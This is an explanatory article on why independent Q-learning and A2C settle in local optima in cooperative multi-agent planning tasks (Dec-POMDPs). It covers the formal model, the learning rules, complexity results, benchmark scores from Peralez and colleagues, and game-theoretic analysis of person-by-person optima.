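# Why independent reinforcement learners get stuck in local optima in cooperative multi-agent planning tasks

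## How do A2C and independent Q-learning learn a cooperative task?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents (robots, software controllers, players in a simulated game) act in the same environment. They share a reward, a single number that scores what the whole team has done, and learn by trial and error to increase it. The simplest way to train such a team is to give each agent its own copy of a method designed for one agent. These agents are called independent learners because each one learns from its own experience and the shared reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

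Independent Q-learning (IQL) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) are the usual independent baselines. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) compares both with a planning algorithm on small benchmark problems, for several of which the best achievable score is nearly known. The learners came close to that score on some problems and finished far below it on others. A natural explanation is that they settled in a local optimum, a combination of behaviours that no small change, or change by one agent alone, improves, even though a much better combination exists. Whether this explanation holds depends on details of the problem and of the two learning rules.

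### Two robots, one reward

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the standard model with two robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can takes two, and the large cans fill faster because more people use them. Each robot knows its own battery level and position, but it can see how full a can is only when the can is within sensor range. It has no access to its teammate's battery or sensor readings. So one robot may find a full large can while the other finds an empty small can, and neither knows what the other has found. The team earns a large reward when both robots empty a large can together and a small reward when one robot empties a small can. It loses reward when a battery runs flat or a can overflows.

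The formal version is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, which with a slight change of letters reads

$$\langle I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ R,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ H,\ \gamma\rangle .$$

- $I$ is the finite set of agents, here the two robots.
- $S$ is the finite set of states. A state records both positions, both battery levels and the contents of every can. A probability distribution $b_0$ governs the state in which an episode starts.
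- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ on reaching $s'$.
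- $H$ is the horizon, the number of time steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With a finite horizon $\gamma$ can simply be 1.

At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives only its own observation. The training algorithm receives the reward, but the learned policies do not take it as input, so an agent cannot use it at run time to guess what its partner did.

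One observation rarely settles what state the world is in, so an agent does better if it remembers its local history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Oliehoek and colleagues also describe a smaller problem, Dec-Tiger, in which two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Each agent can open either door or listen, and a listening agent hears the tiger on the wrong side 15% of the time. If both agents listen, an agent is 85% sure where the tiger is after hearing it once, and about 97% sure after hearing it on the same side again. An agent that acted only on its latest observation would ignore the first sound. According to Amato, such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

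A policy $\pi_i$ maps each local history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The joint policy $\pi$ is one policy per agent, taken together, and its worth is the expected total reward over an episode:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\ \middle|\ b_0,\pi\right].$$

A global optimum is a joint policy with the highest $V$, and at least one global optimum is deterministic. The problem is unusual because each agent's policy $\pi_i$ can depend only on its own history $h_i$, even when the teammate's history would be useful.

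### The rule for independent Q-learning

Q-learning, a single-agent method, stores an estimate $Q$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. In IQL each agent keeps its own table of these estimates, with one entry for every pair of local history and action. At each step agent $i$ usually takes the action with the highest entry and now and then, with a small probability $\epsilon$, a random one. It receives the team reward $r$ and its own observation $o_i$, appends its action and the observation to its history to get $h_i'$, and corrects the entry it has just used:

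$$y_i=r+\gamma\max_{b\in A_i}Q_i(h_i',b),\qquad Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\alpha\,y_i.$$

The target $y_i$ is a newer estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted best entry for the next history. The target minus the old entry is the temporal-difference error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this error that is added to the entry. Suppose a robot's entry for driving towards the large can is 4, and it receives a reward of 1 and arrives at a history whose best entry is 5. With $\gamma=1$ the target is 6 and the error is 2, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the entry moves to 4.2.

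The formula includes neither the state nor the teammate, but both affect $r$ and $o_i$, because the reward depends on the joint action and the observation depends on the resulting state. Amato writes out the expectation and shows that $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ therefore becomes an average over what the teammates did, and had observed, when agent $i$ tried $a_i$ after $h_i$, weighted by how often each case occurred in training. A teammate's random exploratory moves count in this average in the same way as its deliberate ones.

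Independent Q-learning goes back to Tan (1993), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which simulated hunters learned to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter ran Q-learning on the relative position of the nearest prey it could see. When a catch took two hunters, each independent hunter tended to head straight for a prey, and they failed if they had picked different ones. Tan wrote that the trouble was that "they ignore each other". Hunters that could also sense their partner started more slowly but then overtook the independent ones.

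### The rule for A2C

An IQL agent chooses actions from its Q-table and has no explicit policy. An actor-critic method gives each agent an actor and a critic. The actor is a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which assigns a probability to each action and has adjustable parameters $\psi_i$, such as the weights of a neural network. The critic $\hat V_i(h_i)$ estimates the reward still to come from history $h_i$ if all agents keep their current policies.

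The advantage of an action is its value $Q_i$ minus the critic's value for the history, so a positive advantage marks an action that does better than the agent's own average. An agent need not learn $Q_i$ as well to estimate it. In the one-step form that Amato gives under the name independent actor-critic, the critic's temporal-difference error serves as a sample of the advantage. With $v_t$ short for $\hat V_i(h_{i,t})$, the critic's estimate at step $t$, the error and the policy update that uses it are

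$$\delta_{t}=r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-v_t,$$

$$\psi_i\leftarrow\psi_i+\alpha\,\gamma^{t}\,\delta_{t}\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

Moving the policy's parameters along $\nabla\log\pi_i$ makes the action just taken more probable. The update scales this gradient by $\delta_t$, so the action becomes more likely at that history if the step went better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it went worse. The critic's estimate $v_t$ also moves towards $r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}$.

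An A2C agent has the same information as an IQL agent (its own history, its own action and the team reward), so it has the same gaps. If the teammate empties a can while this robot idles, the update credits idling with the reward. Such accidents largely average out over many episodes, but they make each update noisy. An IQL agent with a fixed $\epsilon$ keeps trying random actions at the same rate throughout training, whereas an A2C agent explores by sampling from its own policy, so it explores less as the policy concentrates on fewer actions. Designers often add a bonus for randomness to slow this down.

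### What changes when the teammates learn too

If the teammates' policies were fixed, both learning rules would be valid. Agent $i$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem with a partly hidden state that includes the teammates' histories, and its best policy would be a best response to the teammates' policies. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies treating teammates as part of the environment as exact under that condition and false when all agents learn at the same time.

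Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying to lift the large can gives a reward of 10 if both robots lift and $-2$ if only one does. If a robot's partner lifts with probability $p$, the robot's expected reward for trying is $12p-2$. Early in training, with $p=0.1$, that is $-0.8$. If the partner later lifts half the time, the same action after the same local history has an expected reward of 4, even though the office, the cans and the batteries have not changed. Researchers call this effect non-stationarity. A learner's environment changes over time because it includes other learners.

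Garrido-Merchán notes that in value learning, the update target shifts as the other agents learn, so the estimates may not settle even with unlimited data. Many implementations also train repeatedly on stored experience, which comes from a joint policy that the agents no longer follow. The learned values are then averages over a changing mixture of teammate behaviour and do not describe any one fixed problem.

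The damage is not equal for the two methods. Single-agent Q-learning provably converges to the optimum in fully observable problems under mild conditions, but IQL has no such guarantee, and Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions would make it converge and to what. Policy-gradient learners such as A2C are better placed. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each agent's parameters appear in one term only. When all agents update at the same moment on the same episodes, their separate steps therefore add up to one gradient step on the team's value, and under mild assumptions the process converges to a local optimum. The proofs need agents that run the same algorithm in step with one another and critics that estimate values well enough, conditions that a real run meets only approximately.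 They also promise nothing about how good the local optimum is. (A related notion, the person-by-person optimum, is a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing its own policy alone.)

### Who knows what during training

Peralez and colleagues use A2C and IQL with decentralized training and execution, in which each agent has the same information while learning as it will have while acting, apart from the reward. This regime requires the fewest assumptions and is the only one available when agents must learn during deployment, without a simulator or a shared training phase.

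Centralized training for decentralized execution relaxes the limit on what agents can use in training. The algorithm may then use any available information, such as the teammates' actions and histories or the true state, but after training each agent must act on its own history. Value decomposition, which learns a team value built from one value per agent, is of this type. So are methods with a centralized critic, a value estimate that uses more than one agent's information and is discarded after training. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the planning literature and, before that, to the theory of team decisions from the 1950s onwards, and adds that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. The boundary is therefore unclear. For example, Amato counts agents as centralized if they share one neural network while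 learning, though many papers call such agents independent.

A planner computes a joint policy from the model, meaning the probabilities $T$ and $O$ and the reward function $R$, instead of learning by trial and error. The central planner of Peralez and colleagues tracks the probability of every combination of state and joint history, given the policies it has chosen so far, and selects the decision rules for each time step one agent at a time. The agents then carry out these rules simultaneously, each using its private history. Garrido-Merchán warns that this reformulation is exact for planning but does not carry over directly to learning, because updating those probabilities requires the model, which a learner lacks.

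In all three regimes, the final agents act on the same kind of information, so their scores on one task are comparable. The regimes differ in the information used to find the policies, and a planner's lead over IQL combines the benefit of knowing the model with the benefit of choosing all policies together. A controller that commands every agent at run time instead solves a single-agent problem with a large set of actions. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a scheduler sees a whole warehouse floor and directs every robot. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has only its own sensors, the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP.

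### How hard the problem is for any method

The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon $H$. An agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|\Omega_i|$ observations can encounter $(|\Omega_i|^H-1)/(|\Omega_i|-1)$ different observation histories, and a deterministic policy assigns an action to each. In Dec-Tiger, with three actions and two observations, a horizon of 2 gives 27 policies per agent and 729 joint policies. A horizon of 3 gives almost 4.8 million joint policies, and a horizon of 10, the shortest that Peralez and colleagues report for this task, gives about $10^{976}$.

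Some methods improve on enumeration, but Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is hard in the worst case (later papers usually cite the 2002 journal version). For two or more agents and a horizon smaller than the number of states, deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected total reward is at least $K$ is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution, possibly exponentially long, can be checked in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in it. With one agent, the same question can be answered in polynomial time if the agent sees the state, and with a polynomial amount of memory if it has only partial observations. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm solves every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time,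 and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle asks whether square tiles of given types can cover an enormous grid so that all neighbours match. In the game, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, clashing tiles for adjacent positions, or the wrong tile for the top left corner. An expected score of zero is possible exactly when a valid tiling exists. The difficulty is that each agent must choose a tile for every position without knowing which position the other was shown, so the two policies together have to encode the whole tiling. If both agents could see both positions, they would only have to agree on two tiles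 at a time.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that accepting an approximate solution does not make coordination easier in general. Finding a joint policy for a Dec-POMDP that is guaranteed to be within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum is still NEXP-complete. If the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can decide in general whether a good enough joint policy exists.

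IQL and A2C are fast because each agent does a modest amount of arithmetic per time step and the experimenter stops the run after a set time. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that unless the complexity classes EXP and NEXP coincide, which few theorists expect, no method that takes less than doubly exponential time can guarantee a bound on its absolute error across all Dec-POMDPs. This includes A2C and IQL. The planner of Peralez and colleagues is guaranteed to approach the optimum in the limit, but getting close may take far longer than the hour of computing they allowed it.

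The theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that a given benchmark is hard. Oliehoek and colleagues solved many problems at horizons far longer than doubly exponential growth in computation would suggest. So when a learner does badly on a task that a planner solves within an hour, worst-case hardness is a poor explanation, and the cause must lie in how the learner searches. However, detecting poor performance requires a reliable upper bound on the achievable value, because comparing the learner with other heuristics cannot reveal a failure they all share. In Oliehoek and colleagues' experience, the upper bounds that are quick to compute are too loose to be useful. Small planning problems with a known or nearly known optimum are therefore a good place to look for local optima.

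## What did A2C and independent Q-learning score on the planning benchmarks?

Peralez and colleagues ran A2C and independent Q-learning on seven two-agent tasks with horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps, and compared the scores with those of planners that know the model. Most of the tasks come from masplan.org, a public collection that *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes as a well-known standard. The tasks are small. According to Koops, Junges and Jansen's *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), each agent has nine possible observations in one task, eight in another, five in a third and two in the other four.

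Every run had one processor core and at most one hour. Peralez and colleagues repeated each learning run with three random seeds and reported the best of the three, so a low score in their tables means all three runs scored low, while a high score may come from a single lucky run. The tables don't show the spread between runs.

### The seven tasks

*Tiger* is the two-door Dec-Tiger problem. After an agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door and a new round begins in the same episode. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) describes this as a way of keeping the game infinite. The team loses 2 points each time both agents listen, earns 20 when both open the treasure door, and loses 100 when they open different doors.

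*Recycling* is a simplified version of the can-collecting robot task. Each robot's battery is either high or low, and at each step the robot collects a small can, tries for a big one or recharges. As before, collecting a big can takes both robots, and trying for one is more likely to drain the battery. In *boxpushing*, each of two agents can push a small box alone, or the two can push a larger box together.

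In two of the tasks, two agents try to meet on a grid. In *gridsmall*, the grid has four cells, and each agent senses its column but not its row. A move goes wrong half the time, while staying put always works. The team earns 1 point for each step that both agents spend in the same cell. In *grid3x3*, each agent senses its own cell exactly but never its partner's. The grid has two meeting points, and the team earns 1 point for each step that both agents spend at the same one.

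In *mars*, rovers must coordinate their routes to visit sites of interest and collect data. In the last task, *mabc* (multi-access broadcast channel), two agents share a channel that carries one packet per time step. If both transmit at once, the packets collide and neither gets through. This is one of the oldest examples in the field, and Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, used it to motivate decentralized planning, along with the tiger problem and a meeting task.

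### Scores with two agents

The planner is a variant of the oSARSA algorithm, and its scores are a good but imperfect yardstick on most tasks. Koops and colleagues list upper bounds on the optimum, some from earlier work and some from their own method. That method reveals the true state to the agents every few steps, so it can overestimate but not underestimate what they could achieve. The planner's scores at horizon 100 compare with these bounds and the learners' scores as follows, with percentages given as shares of the planner's score.

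| Task | Planner | A2C | IQL | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recycling | 308.79 | 308.40 (99.9%) | 308.72 (over 99.9%) | 308.79 |
| grid3x3 | 94.35 | 92.34 (97.9%) | 94.32 (over 99.9%) | 94.38 |
| mabc | 90.76 | 90.20 (99.4%) | 90.20 (99.4%) | 90.76 |
| gridsmall | 78.37 | 56.92 (72.6%) | 47.79 (61.0%) | none |
| mars | 255.18 | 152.52 (59.8%) | 124.73 (48.9%) | 265.73 |
| boxpushing | 2366.21 | 599.97 (25.4%) | 560.16 (23.7%) | 2453.43 |
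| tiger | 170.91 | −184.71 | −165.42 | 206.44 |

On recycling and mabc, the planner's score equals the upper bound, so it is optimal to two decimals. Its score is at most 0.03 below optimal on grid3x3, and at most about 4% below on boxpushing and mars. The bound for tiger is looser. Gridsmall has no usable bound, because the version that Koops and colleagues solved gives different values at the same horizon.

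Some policies score higher than the planner's. Koops and colleagues found one worth 2433.51 on boxpushing, and in Peralez and colleagues' appendix, variants of the planner with some features switched off reached 256.77 on mars and 82.14 on gridsmall. Comparing the learners with these values instead would lower each learner's share by at most four percentage points, so the large gaps in the table do not depend on which planner is used for comparison.

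Both learners come within about 2% of the planner on recycling, grid3x3 and mabc, and the small losses look harmless. On recycling, A2C scores 0.38 or 0.39 below the planner at every horizon from 10 to 100, which suggests that it loses these points once per episode. On grid3x3, it scores 2.01 below the planner at horizons 40 and 100. Both gain exactly 60 points between those horizons, one for each extra step, so A2C's agents evidently meet and stay together, but meet about two steps later than the planner's.

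A2C and IQL did worst on Tiger, where their scores were negative and so can't be expressed as a percentage of the planner's. A team that only ever listens scores −200 over 100 steps. A2C beat that by 15 points, IQL by 35 and the planner by 371. Both learners did far better than agents that act at random, which score about −4622 according to Koops and colleagues, but mostly by learning not to open the doors. Measured from the random policy, both closed about 93% of the distance to the planner, but measured from the policy of always listening, A2C closed 4% and IQL 9%.

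A2C and IQL did less badly at shorter horizons. On tiger at horizon 10, where always listening would score −20, A2C scored −0.78 and IQL −1.30, against 15.18 for the planner. The learners' share of the planner's score changes with episode length on boxpushing, mars and gridsmall.

| Task and learner | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 40 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxpushing, A2C | 24% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
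| boxpushing, IQL | 99.7% | 54% | 30% | 24% |
| mars, A2C | 68% | 66% | 65% | 60% |
| mars, IQL | 67% | 67% | 63% | 49% |
| gridsmall, A2C | 83% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| gridsmall, IQL | 88% | 82% | 76% | 61% |

On boxpushing, A2C earns about 6 points per step at every horizon, a quarter of what the planner earns, as though it had found the same low-scoring routine each time. IQL scored 223.48 at horizon 10, where the planner scored 224.26 and the upper bound is 224.51, so an independent learner can find an almost perfect joint policy for this task. At horizon 20, IQL scored only 31 points more than at horizon 10, while the planner's score more than doubled. IQL may have fallen behind because of too little training as well as a worse local optimum, since an hour of computing allows fewer episodes when each is longer, and longer episodes have many more local histories to learn about.

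Neither learner is better overall. At horizon 100, A2C leads on boxpushing, mars and gridsmall, IQL leads on recycling, grid3x3 and tiger, and they tie on mabc. IQL leads by at most a point or two on recycling and grid3x3, while A2C leads by 9 to 40 points on its three benchmarks.

Koops and colleagues also searched for policies in which each agent considers only the time step and its latest observation. These policies score 308.79 on recycling, 94.32 on grid3x3 and 90.74 on mabc, so the three tasks on which the learners succeed need almost no memory. On boxpushing, however, the search found a policy that scores 1905.81, more than three times either learner's score, and on mars it found one that scores 221.14. Because the learners missed much better policies that needed hardly any memory, the difficulty of remembering long histories cannot fully explain their low scores on these two tasks.

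### Scores with larger teams

Peralez and colleagues also tested teams of three to seven agents on versions of tiger, recycling and gridsmall. They took the first two from *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye, 2024) and extended gridsmall themselves. The older planners mostly fail with more than two agents. The oSARSA variant that chooses all agents' rules at once ran out of time on every three-agent task except recycling.

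In many-robot recycling, the team can pick up a big can only if all robots try at the same step. In the earlier paper, the reward is 2 points per robot for small cans and 5 per robot for a big can, with a 10-point penalty if only some robots try for the big can. The scores at horizon 10 are below, with the original two-robot task for comparison.

| Robots | Planner | A2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
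| 2 | 31.86 | 31.48 (99%) | 31.48 (99%) |
| 3 | 85.23 | 45.83 (54%) | 47.51 (56%) |
| 4 | 108.92 | 57.70 (53%) | 55.49 (51%) |
| 5 | 133.84 | 74.50 (56%) | 72.88 (54%) |
| 6 | 159.00 | 86.37 (54%) | 79.83 (50%) |
| 7 | 185.50 | 85.07 (46%) | 91.07 (49%) |

The learners' scores drop from nearly optimal to about half of the best value when a third robot is added, and adding more robots changes little. Team size is probably not the only cause. The planner's score per robot per step rises from 1.6 with two robots to 2.8 with three, which suggests that the larger tasks also give higher rewards for joint lifts than the original task.

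With seven robots, the planner scores 45.50, 80.50, 115.50, 150.50 and 185.50 at horizons 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so every two extra steps add exactly 35 points, or 5 per robot. This fits a repeating cycle in which all seven robots lift a big can together and then all recharge. At horizon 10, the learners score about 1.2 or 1.3 points per robot per step, which is consistent with robots that mostly collect small cans and recharge on their own.

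With seven robots and a horizon of 4, A2C scored 57.11. If the rewards are the same as in the earlier paper, small cans alone could bring at most 56 points in that time, so the robots must have learned to lift a big can together in at least one run. At horizon 6, A2C scored 64.49, only about 7 points more, while the planner scored 115.50.

In many-agent tiger the rewards depend on the proportion of agents that listen or open the right door, so the best possible step still scores 20 and one in which everyone listens still scores −2. The penalty for opening the wrong door ranges from 100 when one agent does so to 50 when all do, so agents lose less when they make the same mistake together. The earlier paper scales its rewards differently, so its tiger scores are not comparable. With five agents, IQL scored about a point more than constant listening at horizons 4, 6 and 8 (−14.97 against −16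 at horizon 8). At horizon 10 it scored −131.91, while constant listening would have scored −20 and the planner scored 2.41. A2C did worse than constant listening at every horizon with five agents, and its best run at horizon 2 scored −30, when listening twice would have scored −4.

The versions of Gridsmall with more agents give 1 point only when all the agents share a cell. With three agents at horizon 10, the planner scored 5.62, A2C 0.34 and IQL 0.57. Three agents placed at random over four cells would share a cell one step in sixteen, or about 0.6 points in ten steps, so neither learner did better than chance. With four agents, which should be harder, A2C scored 1.50 and IQL 1.84, against the planner's 4.09. No obvious property of the task explains why the learners improved, and with three seeds per entry, a difference of this size may reflect unstable runs more than team size.

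### How Peralez and colleagues read the scores

Peralez and colleagues write that A2C and IQL "are competitive on two weakly-coupled domains", recycling and grid3x3, and "get stuck in local optima" on the others. By weakly coupled they mean, roughly, that one agent's choices have little effect on what its partner should do. The 2024 paper had similarly reported that, after 30-minute runs, the two learners came close to the planner in some weakly coupled tasks and otherwise risked getting stuck. In the appendix to the newer paper, Peralez and colleagues add that such methods "are not geared to find an optimal solution" unless the problem is weakly coupled.

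The table supports the broad contrast, but the list of successes should also include mabc. Both learners reach 99.4% of the optimum on mabc at horizon 100 and about 99% at the shorter horizons, a smaller gap than A2C's on grid3x3, which is on the list. Mabc is also less obviously a weakly coupled task, since one agent's transmission can ruin the other's.

One sentence in the appendix says that A2C and IQL settled far from the best-known values for recycling at horizon 10 with both two and four robots, but the table supports this only for four. With two robots, both learners scored 31.48 and the best-known value is 31.86, a gap of 1.2%. The same appendix elsewhere gives two-robot recycling as its example of a problem that such learners can solve. The most likely explanation is loose wording, because the sentence describes the plots for both team sizes at once. Citing the paper for the claim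 that independent learners fail on recycling is accurate only for three or more robots.

The authors' explanation fits IQL's result on boxpushing less well. IQL's share of the planner's score falls from 99.7% at horizon 10 to 24% at horizon 100, although the boxes, the rewards and the ways one agent affects the other stay the same. If coupling is a fixed property of the task, it cannot explain that fall by itself. Either the longer episodes create local optima that the short ones lack, or an hour of training was enough for horizon 10 but far too little for horizon 100.

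## What is a local optimum when several agents learn at once?

Papers on Dec-POMDPs call a team's policies a "local optimum" either when no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone, or when no small adjustment of all the policies together improves it. Planners that re-optimize one agent at a time stop at the first kind, while gradient learners such as A2C stop at the second. The two kinds overlap but are not identical.

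### Person-by-person optimality

Let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for the policies of all agents except $i$. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a person-by-person optimum if

$$V(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy }\pi_i .$$

Person-by-person optimality compares $\pi^*$ only with joint policies that differ from it in one agent's part. A global optimum, which has the highest $V$ of all joint policies, always passes this test, but much worse joint policies can pass it too. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes that when all agents share one reward, person-by-person optimality is the same as a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others. In a team, then, a Nash equilibrium may be a poor outcome that the agents can improve on only if at least two of them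 change their policies at once.

The idea comes from team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded in the 1950s and 1960s. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) describes team theory as the study of several decision-makers who each observe some information, each choose an action, and together affect one objective. Radner asked when a person-by-person optimum is also the global optimum. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), his work led to an answer for static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. In these teams, the two coincide if the cost function is convex (bowl-shaped) and meets some minor regularity conditions.

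Suppose two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$ to minimize $(x+y-1)^2+x^2+y^2$. Each agent's best response to the other's number $z$ is $(1-z)/2$. If they start at $y=0$ and take turns, they choose 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, and both numbers approach 1/3, the global minimum. The agents in the planning benchmarks choose among a few discrete actions, and their actions change what their teammates see later, so Radner's conditions do not hold.

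### A game with two actions

The same paper on risk-seeking policy iteration illustrates the problem with a one-step game. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, and the team receives the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays $a$** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays $b$** | −10 | 6 |

The global optimum is $(b,b)$. The pair $(a,a)$ is also a person-by-person optimum, because the reward falls from 2 to −10 if either agent switches alone.

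If an agent's partner plays $a$ with probability $q$, the agent expects $2q-10(1-q)=12q-10$ from $a$ and $-10q+6(1-q)=6-16q$ from $b$. Action $a$ is better when $q>16/28$, or about 0.57. An agent whose partner plays $a$ more often than that should therefore play $a$ too, even though both agents would earn more if they both played $b$.

If the agents take turns adopting a best response, their starting policies alone decide which reward they reach. When both start by playing $a$ with probability 0.9, agent 1 expects 0.8 from $a$ and −8.4 from $b$, so it switches to always playing $a$. Agent 2 does the same, and the team settles at a reward of 2. When both start by playing $a$ with probability 0.1, agent 1 expects −8.8 from $a$ and 4.4 from $b$, and the team ends at 6. Under the first pair of starting policies, the agents choose the best pair of actions only once in a hundred plays on average.

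Gradient learners divide the starting points in a slightly different way. If agent 1 plays $a$ with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, the team's value is

$$V(p,q)=28pq-16p-16q+6,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial p}=28q-16,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial q}=28p-16 .$$

When the probabilities $p$ and $q$ are both above $4/7$, both rise to 1 and the team ends at $(a,a)$. When both are below $4/7$, both fall to 0 and the team ends at $(b,b)$. If one is above and the other below, small gradient steps lead to $(a,a)$ when $p+q$ is more than $8/7$ and to $(b,b)$ when it is less. The set of starting points that lead to each outcome is its basin of attraction. The basin of $(a,a)$, the inferior outcome, covers $18/49$ of the square of starting points, about 37%.

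A team that starts with even odds, $p=q=0.5$, lies in the better basin however large the penalty for a mismatch, provided the penalty is the same for both mismatches. With a penalty of $k$, the threshold is $(6+k)/(8+2k)$, which is always above one half. With three actions, a team that starts with even odds can lie in a worse basin, as in the climbing game, a standard test problem.

The game has a third person-by-person optimum, in which both agents play $a$ with probability $4/7$ and the team's value is about −3.14. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, because both actions are worth the same to it. But the value rises if both agents shift the same way by any amount, so this point is a saddle and even slight noise moves learners off it. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves this more generally for tasks in which all agents see the state. Strict equilibria, where any change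 by one agent alone lowers the value, are local maxima, while equilibria in which every agent gives every action some probability are saddle points.

### Why independent policy gradients climb the team's value

Teammates that learn make each agent's environment change over time, so one might expect the learning itself to create bad stopping points. For policy-gradient methods it does not. Let $\tau$ be a whole episode, with the states, observations and actions of all agents, and let $G(\tau)$ be its total reward. The probability of the episode is

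$$P(\tau\mid\pi)=b_0(s_0)\prod_{t}T(s_t,\mathbf a_t,s_{t+1})\,O(\mathbf a_t,s_{t+1},\mathbf o_{t+1})\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Agent $i$'s parameters $\psi_i$ appear only in the terms for its own actions, so differentiating with respect to $\psi_i$ removes the task's dynamics and every teammate's policy:

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}\log P(\tau\mid\pi)=\sum_t\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}).$$

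Since $V(\pi)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\pi)\,G(\tau)$, and the derivative of $P$ is $P$ times the derivative of $\log P$,

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}V(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

Agent $i$ can observe everything inside the brackets: the shared return, its own history and its own actions. If every agent follows its own estimate at the same time, the team follows the gradient of $V$ with respect to all the parameters. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved the stronger result that, from the same start and on the same data, the separate agents make exactly the same updates as one central algorithm that adjusts all their policies. The proof holds under partial observability but requires the agents to learn simultaneously.

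A2C replaces the return with the critic's temporal-difference error. This leaves the expected direction unchanged if the critic is accurate, and bends it otherwise.

So $V$ determines the points where exact, synchronized gradient learners stop. Gradient ascent run on both policies from one computer would stop at the same points. Noisy estimates can slow the ascent, and overly large steps can lower $V$, but both would affect the single-computer algorithm in the same way.

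The local optima arise because the agents choose separately. In the two-action game, a central controller that drew both actions together could move probability $w$ directly from $(a,a)$ to $(b,b)$, and the value $2+4w$ would rise steadily to 6. Separate agents cannot do this. If each starts at $a$ and then plays $b$ with probability $x$, their actions sometimes mismatch and the value is $2-24x+28x^2$, which falls until $x=3/7$ and does not return to 2 until $x=6/7$.

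Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a meal. A central chooser can serve vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. If one agent picks the drink and another independently picks the food at the same rates, they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

### Why independent Q-learning has no such guarantee

A small enough gradient step cannot lower $V$, so $V$ measures progress. IQL has no comparable quantity. When another action's entry in an agent's table overtakes that of the preferred action, the agent's preference switches entirely to that action, however small the difference, and the switch can lower the team's value.

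In the two-action game this can produce a cycle. Suppose agent 1 currently prefers $a$, agent 2 prefers $b$, and their tables are mirror images. Both receive −10 and lower the entry they just used. After some steps the other action looks better to both, so they switch simultaneously to $b$ and $a$ and again receive −10. Without exploration the cycle would never end, but in such a small game a random move by one agent soon breaks the symmetry. Gradient learners that start in a similar position, at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, raise the value steadily and end at $(b,b)$.

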